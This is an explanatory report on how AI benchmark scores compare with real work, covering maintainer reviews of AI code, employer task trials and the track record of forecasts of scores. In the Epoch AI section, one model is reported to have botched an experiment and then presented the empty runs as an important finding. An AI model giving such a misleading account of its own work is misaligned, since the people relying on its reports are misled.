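Most answers in *Humanity's First Exam* are short and easy to grade. Software is harder to judge because automatic tests check what the code does, but the people who run a project also need to be able to read and maintain it.

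In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 programming tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. In 38% of attempts, give or take 19 points, the model's code passed all the hidden tests that a programmer had written for the task. METR's staff then examined 15 of the solutions, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to use. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not work properly.

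METR estimated that a programmer would need an average of 26 minutes per task to finish the four that passed and 42 minutes per task across all 15, which implies about 48 minutes for each one that failed. These estimates are very rough, but all are well below 1.3 hours. The score of 38% overstated how often the model finished a task, but a score of 0% would understate how much it could help a programmer who could quickly see what needed fixing. The two projects also have stricter standards than much other software, and METR thought instructions tailored to each project might have closed some of the gap.

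A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), had four maintainers review 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, by five AI models. Maintainers decide which PRs are merged into main, the official version of a project's code. The PRs covered 95 tasks from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. METR did not tell the maintainers which PRs came from AI, and asked them to overlook missing tests.

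The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below those from automatic tests, and they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored a project's conventions, but others broke other code or did not fix the original problem. SWE-bench's tests can therefore be too lenient, as well as too strict in the way OpenAI's audit had found.

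A forecaster needs to know whether the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance is growing. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes, because many of the additional passing changes were badly written. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved mainly in code quality. Over the whole period, acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5). The difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR counted only models that were the best available at release. METR considers this weak evidence that the gap is growing.

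Even a constant gap would make a forecast date too early. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes using the tests and 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions. If horizons double every 131 days, as METR found on its own tasks, that difference is nearly a year of progress, though the estimates from SWE-bench are much less stable.

METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. The models had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after comments from a reviewer. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and may have recognised some of the changes written by humans. Models released since Claude Sonnet 4.5 might do better.

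As models improve, their mistakes can also become harder to spot. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of 91 tasks. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that appear only when information from several sources is combined, which a hurried reviewer could also miss.

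### AI at Epoch AI

Epoch AI's staff have tested models on their own work and judged the results by the standards they apply to one another. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes an early attempt in which the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his regular tasks. The agents failed all of them, though Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues expanded the experiment to five kinds of task, including graphic design and planning research. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to a model.

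The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both met 65% of the requirements, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A mistake like this can ruin an experiment that meets most of the other requirements.

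As with multi-step tasks, meeting every requirement is much harder than meeting most of them. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. If the chance for each requirement rises to 82%, the model meets all ten 14% of the time, and at 95% it does so 60% of the time.

In the next round, in November, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to rely on them to check their own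 work.

If the two rounds are comparable, GPT-6.2 Astra gained about five index points over GPT-6 Astra without getting better at Epoch AI's work. But the tasks are few and come from a single employer, and the choice of tasks also affects the result. Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI removes each task once models can do it, models will always seem to fail everything that remains.

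### Jobs without a benchmark

Researchers prefer tasks that they can describe completely and grade easily, but much of the work people do is hard to describe completely and hard to grade. In October 2026, Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compared 29 benchmarks with O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The benchmarks included 924 of the 18,797 tasks in the database, or about 5%. Only 208 of 923 occupations had at least one task with five or more benchmark questions.

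| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Business and financial | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Office and administrative | 21 of 51 | 41% |
| Science | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Education and library | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

In ten other families, mainly of manual and service jobs, only 15 of 382 occupations are covered. The map can also overstate coverage, because an occupation counts as covered even if most of its tasks are missing.

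Mercor sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, so it benefits if they believe there are large gaps to fill. It also counted only public, unsaturated benchmarks that test models as agents. This leaves out older exams, such as the medical questions in MMLU, and companies' private tests. An occupation without a benchmark on the map may still have had some testing.

Even benchmarks that cover many occupations can become less representative of real work as developers try to raise their scores. GDPval tests knowledge work from 44 occupations, and Mercor sells access to an extended version with unpublished tasks. Five recent models scored 79% to 86% on the public version but 58% to 65% on Mercor's. Claude Fable 5 came last of the five on the public tasks and first on Mercor's. Mercor's tasks may be harder, but that would not easily explain the change in order. Some developers may also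 have trained their models on tasks similar to the public ones.

The preference for tasks that are easy to grade also affects training. METR points out that developers often train models on problems whose answers a program can check, so models may improve faster on these than on work that needs human judgement. If so, benchmark scores would overstate both how well models do the rest of the job and how fast they are improving at it. The trend in scores could still be a fair guide to progress if AI judges become good enough to train models on less clearly defined work.

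Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue against choosing tasks by occupation or share of the economy. They expect AI to affect some fields far more than others, and point out that many tasks are already not worth the price of the best models. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance, and they deliberately left out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to track the most valuable uses of leading models, but it can't support a forecast of when AI will match people across the economy.

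### Developers who worked more slowly with AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure whether AI helps people get more work done, and found that experienced open-source developers took longer when they could use it. In *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, Becker (2025) contrasts this result with the rapid rise in benchmark scores. The best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so METR had not expected a slowdown.

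The 18 tasks in METR's comparison of automatic tests and human review came from this trial, and METR thinks the difference between test results and reviewers' judgments explains part of the slowdown. A developer who receives code that passes its tests may still have to write documentation, add tests and tidy the code before the project can use it. The developers' experience probably mattered too, since someone who already knows a project has less to gain from a tool that works at a newcomer's level.

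The trial tested tools from early 2025, and METR has found it difficult to update. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), some developers kept tasks out of the study because they expected AI to speed them up. AI would then help less with the remaining tasks, and the measured benefit would be too small. Many developers also run several agents at once. If a developer completes three tasks in parallel over three hours, each task takes three hours from start to finish, but the developer has spent an average of only one hour on each. METR is redesigning the study and considering other methods, such as automated analysis of agents' transcripts. The original slowdown is therefore weak evidence about how AI affects developers today.

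### Work that no score predicted

Benchmark scores can also understate what AI can do. Most benchmarks need an answer key, so they leave out problems that nobody has solved. In June 2026 the best model solved about six of the ten research mathematics problems in First Proof. Five months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A forecaster would not have expected this from the First Proof result or from a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4.

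Kelly and colleagues cite Alpöge's work as an example of AI's uneven abilities, since leading models still miscount objects in pictures. The two facts are easier to reconcile given that tasks differ in how often a model has to be right. A system that settles insurance claims without supervision needs to be right almost every time. A mathematician with a proof checker needs only one correct proof, because the checker rejects the failures. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, 500 attempts give it a 99% chance of finding at least one. A low reliability score is therefore a serious weakness for settling claims but a minor one for finding proofs.

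Human guidance can also make up for some of a model's weaknesses. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end. The proof shows what an expert can achieve with AI, but it doesn't show that AI can do a mathematician's whole job.

A model can bring a large improvement in one kind of work and almost none in another. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, but considers it no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

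Gaps between test scores and paid work can also close quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. People judge whether a client would find the result at least as good as a professional's. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

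That rise took eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Not all of it came from better models. The newer agents could also operate more than 30 professional programs, work for up to 24 hours on each project and revise their output after criticism from a second agent. Most of their work still fell short, and The Decoder judged that none of the three Claude Fable 5 examples on display would pass as finished.

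Two scores are too few to show how fast the success rate will rise. A straight line through 2.5% and 15.8% would reach 50% after another 21 months, while a logistic curve through the same scores, with a ceiling of 100%, would reach it after seven.

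## How forecasts based on benchmark scores have fared

Since 2021, several contests and surveys have asked people to predict benchmark scores a year or more ahead. Most of the predictions were too low, some by tens of points. Famous forecasts of what would follow from high scores, such as the end of a profession, have more often been too early.

### The contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group launched a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. The best known were MATH, a set of competition problems with free-form answers, and MMLU, the 57-subject exam. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probability distributions for the best score any system would have on 30 June in each of the next four years. Every question carried a $5,000 prize. The forecasters chose their own methods, typically combining past trends, similar cases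 and expert opinion.

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares forecasts for four benchmarks with the results in June 2022. When the forecasts were made, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best score was 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions. The forecasts were more accurate on the other two benchmarks, with progress somewhat faster than predicted on a video test and somewhat slower on adversarial CIFAR-10, which uses pictures altered to fool the system.

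The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text, which Google released on the very day of the deadline. A day earlier the best score was still about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high. One year's result is therefore a poor measure of the forecasters' skill, but their longer forecast was also far too low. They expected MATH scores to be just over 50% in June 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high. The best score was already 94.8% by 1 January 2025, according to a question on the crowd forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (2021). (The crowd's final forecast there was 95%, but the question stayed open until the day it was settled.)

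The forecasters had little to extrapolate from, because few models had been tested on MATH and nearly all their scores were very low. As the earlier examples of curve fitting showed, forecasters can't tell from such scores when the steep rise will come. Hypermind also limited how wide a distribution could be, which may have made the forecasters look more certain than they were. But the limit can't be the whole explanation. Steinhardt paid another group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a forecast without it, and that forecast put a score of 50.3% at around the 75th percentile for 2026, four years after Minerva reached that score.

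Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 by listing possible improvements, such as better prompts and larger models, and estimating how much each would add. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that accuracy reached 69.6% on MATH, the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and 86.4% on MMLU, the 66th. Metaculus forecasters did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again did badly on MMLU. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

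Listing the improvements helped because it added information that the past scores did not contain. But Steinhardt forgot that larger models usually train on more data too, and two good forecasts are too few to show that the method is reliable.

### Superforecasters and experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events such as elections and wars. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows the average probability that each group had given to four AI results, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

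| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. But the same advances in language models contributed to all four results, so the four forecasting errors are far from independent.

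Part of the difference between the groups probably came from who had heard of Minerva. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, only five points above what Minerva had just scored. Steinhardt suggests that they missed the news, or ran out of time to use it, while the experts knew about it.

The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their median forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 were at least 30 times too high.

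Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, neither group beat a simple program that extended the current trend, and even the median of all their forecasts did not clearly beat it. This supports extrapolation less than it seems to, because many of the questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that did not happen, and before Minerva the trend on MATH was almost flat.

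### Predicting scores from release dates

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a formula in place of human judgement. They first predicted a model's general rating from its release date and then its benchmark score from the rating. The ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, and work like chess ratings. If t is the release date, the two steps are

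rating = a + b × t

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(g + h × rating)))

The constants a, b, g and h are estimated from past data. Substituting the first equation into the second gives an ordinary logistic curve over time, with a steepness of b × h. The advantage of using two equations is that all the models, including weaker ones, help to determine h, although only models that led the field at release determine b.

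In back-tests on 38 models and six benchmarks, predicting scores directly from the release date gave a typical error of 12.5 points for leading models. Using the date to predict a model's chat rating, and the rating to predict its score, reduced the error to 9.5 points. Replacing the chat rating with a measure of general ability extracted from other benchmarks, like the one Ruan and colleagues had used, reduced it to 8.2. Pimpale and colleagues still chose the chat rating because it was available for almost every leading model. Some of the back-tests covered only two months, so they were weak evidence of how well the method would predict a year ahead.

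The forecasts also depended on the tools the models would be given. With a simple set of tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, but the best public result with the same model was 62.2%. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made a low forecast from their own simple setup and a high one that included the best published results. For January 2026, they predicted 54% and 87%.

AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, surveyed 421 people about some of the same benchmarks. Cybench consists of tasks from cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld tests simple computer use. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research problems, scored so that 1 equals an expert baseline. The results come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

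| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, January 2026 | Survey median, end of 2025 | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 (simple setup only) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | no forecast | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | no forecast | 40% | 40.7% |

The formula and the survey made similar errors on the first two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, both forecasts were six or seven points too high. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed a ceiling of 100%, which would be too high if some tasks were faulty. Epoch AI doubts that faulty tasks explain the error, because models had collectively solved 87% of the tasks, and later models scored above 95%.

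On Cybench both forecasts were too low, by 16 and 20 points. Some survey participants had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might suggest their models were good at cyberattacks. Pimpale and colleagues were instead limited by how few teams had yet tried hard to score well on Cybench. They had also warned that progress might be faster than predicted because most of their data predated reasoning models.

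The forecasters' biggest miss was on RE-Bench, where they had results for only eight models. They expected models to match the expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models appear to have passed it about a year early, though that score covers only five of the seven problems. The interval contained the right date, but a range of nearly eight years is too wide to be much use for planning. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was closer. Their central date for a score of 90% was March 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview had passed that score by early May, although memorised solutions may have helped.

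The survey's participants were fairly realistic about their uncertainty. The 80% intervals they gave contained the result between 70% and 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark. But they were an unusual group. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so typical forecasters might not have done as well.

### FrontierMath and the changed answer key

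The survey's almost perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck, because the errors of two groups of participants largely cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, when the previous best was 2%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 24% was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Their median turned out to be about 30 points too low, and the median of those who answered afterwards was about ten points too high.

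Epoch AI's reviewer had expected a score well above 50%, and thought even 75% was reasonable, because many of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. The review attributes the miss to misjudging how hard the problems were for AI and reading too much into o3's score. But the original reasoning may have been better than the reviewer believed. The later 2026 audit found enough errors to limit scores on the original Tiers 1–3 to about 57%, so a score of 40.7% was equivalent to about 71% on sound problems.

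The same errors affect longer forecasts. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel that surveys 339 experts, as well as superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. About 23% of experts expected at least 90% on Tiers 1–3. On the original version, a model that answered every question correctly would have scored below 75%. On the corrected version, the best model scored 87% in June 2026, about four years before the median expert expected a score of 75%.

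The writer Benjamin Todd joined this panel in August 2025 and predicted scores on Tiers 1–3 of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he compares these predictions with scores of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The 40% matches the original version of the benchmark, but the 94% must come from the corrected version because it is far above the original's ceiling.

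Todd's miss therefore looks larger than it was. A model that scores 94% on the corrected version would have scored about 54% on the original (0.94 × 57%), which is 22 points above the forecast rather than 62. Converting the forecast instead gives 56% on the corrected version for 32% on the original, a miss of 38 points. The new answer key accounts for about two-thirds of the apparent error by the first calculation and two-fifths by the second.

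The forecast was still clearly too low. Models passed 32% on the original version a year before the forecast's target date, and GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50% on that version.

### Who missed by how much

Todd's review covers 18 months of forecasts by several groups. The superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. The table shows some of the forecasts.

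| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Just over 3 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

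Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often predicted a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the faster rate did not last. He also failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. On the logit scale, those two rises are 0.7 and 0.8 units, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.2.

Many people still expected a slowdown in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a panel survey that opened on 20 April. The median superforecaster predicted an 80% time horizon of 3.5 hours by the end of the year, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. The longest horizon measured by the time the survey opened was 1.5 hours. If it kept doubling every 131 days, it would reach about 5.8 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while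 the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He thought that models might do well on FrontierMath, where the answers are known, long before they could produce new ideas. OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

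Some detailed forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what happened and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, later revised that figure to about 75%. The scenario's revenue forecast, however, was too low. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

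### Scores and consequences

Forecasts that AI would replace people have a different record. The best-known example is Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by August 2026 and counted four as wrong: Hinton's, and three that said that by 2025 AI would write 90% of code, be smarter than any human, and join the workforce as agents. The one it counted as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, was a forecast about a test score.

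The evidence that people overestimate the consequences of AI progress is much weaker than the evidence that they underestimate benchmark scores. The 421 people in the 2025 survey underestimated one consequence, revenue. Their median forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together was $16 billion a year, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct one would still have given only $19.2 billion. The same people did overestimate public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

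Forecasters have underestimated how well AI would score on tests and how much people would use it and pay for it. The forecasts that came too early were that AI would take over a whole occupation, such as radiology, which depends on much more than the tested skill.

Even this comparison mixes different kinds of forecaster. Most of the score forecasts are medians from contests and panels, while the failed predictions about jobs are bold statements by individuals. According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. A fairer test would be to ask the same people to predict both a score and what would happen to a particular occupation if AI reached it.

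### Which forecasts get counted

AI Forecast Ledger says it records the "loudest" predictions. These tend to be extreme, and extreme predictions are more likely to fail. A speaker who said in 2016 that hospitals would still be short of radiologists in ten years would probably have been forgotten. A list of famous forecasts therefore exaggerates how often people were too early in predicting that AI would replace workers.

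Scoring forecasts before their date creates the opposite bias. The best score on a benchmark can rise but never fall, so only forecasts that are too low can be proved wrong early. A forecast of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 was already wrong in September, when scores reached 94%, but a forecast of 99% could still have come true. Todd's review, published in October, includes several forecasts for the end of 2026. One of them, a median of $225 billion for the revenue of the leading AI companies, may prove too high but does not yet count as a miss.

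In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, another early review, Ajeya Cotra scored her January forecasts five months before they were due. By early March, her forecast of the 50% time horizon already looked too low. She had a good record, having come third in the 2025 survey, but still made the same error. Early scoring can't explain the misses on MATH in 2022 or Cybench in 2025, because those forecasts had come due.

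Reviewers also tend to follow the benchmarks that remain interesting. Steinhardt's contest covered four benchmarks, but his second review scored only the forecasts for MATH and MMLU. It left out adversarial CIFAR-10, the one where progress had been slower than predicted. If reviews regularly drop benchmarks with disappointing progress, the remaining results will make forecasters look too cautious.

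Forecasters' tendency to underestimate scores may also be recent. A 2023 review of Metaculus forecasts published by Open Philanthropy cites an analysis of 64 AI questions settled by July 2021. The analysis found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Forecasters who now raise every estimate to correct for past underestimates could overshoot, as those who answered the FrontierMath question just after o3's announcement did.
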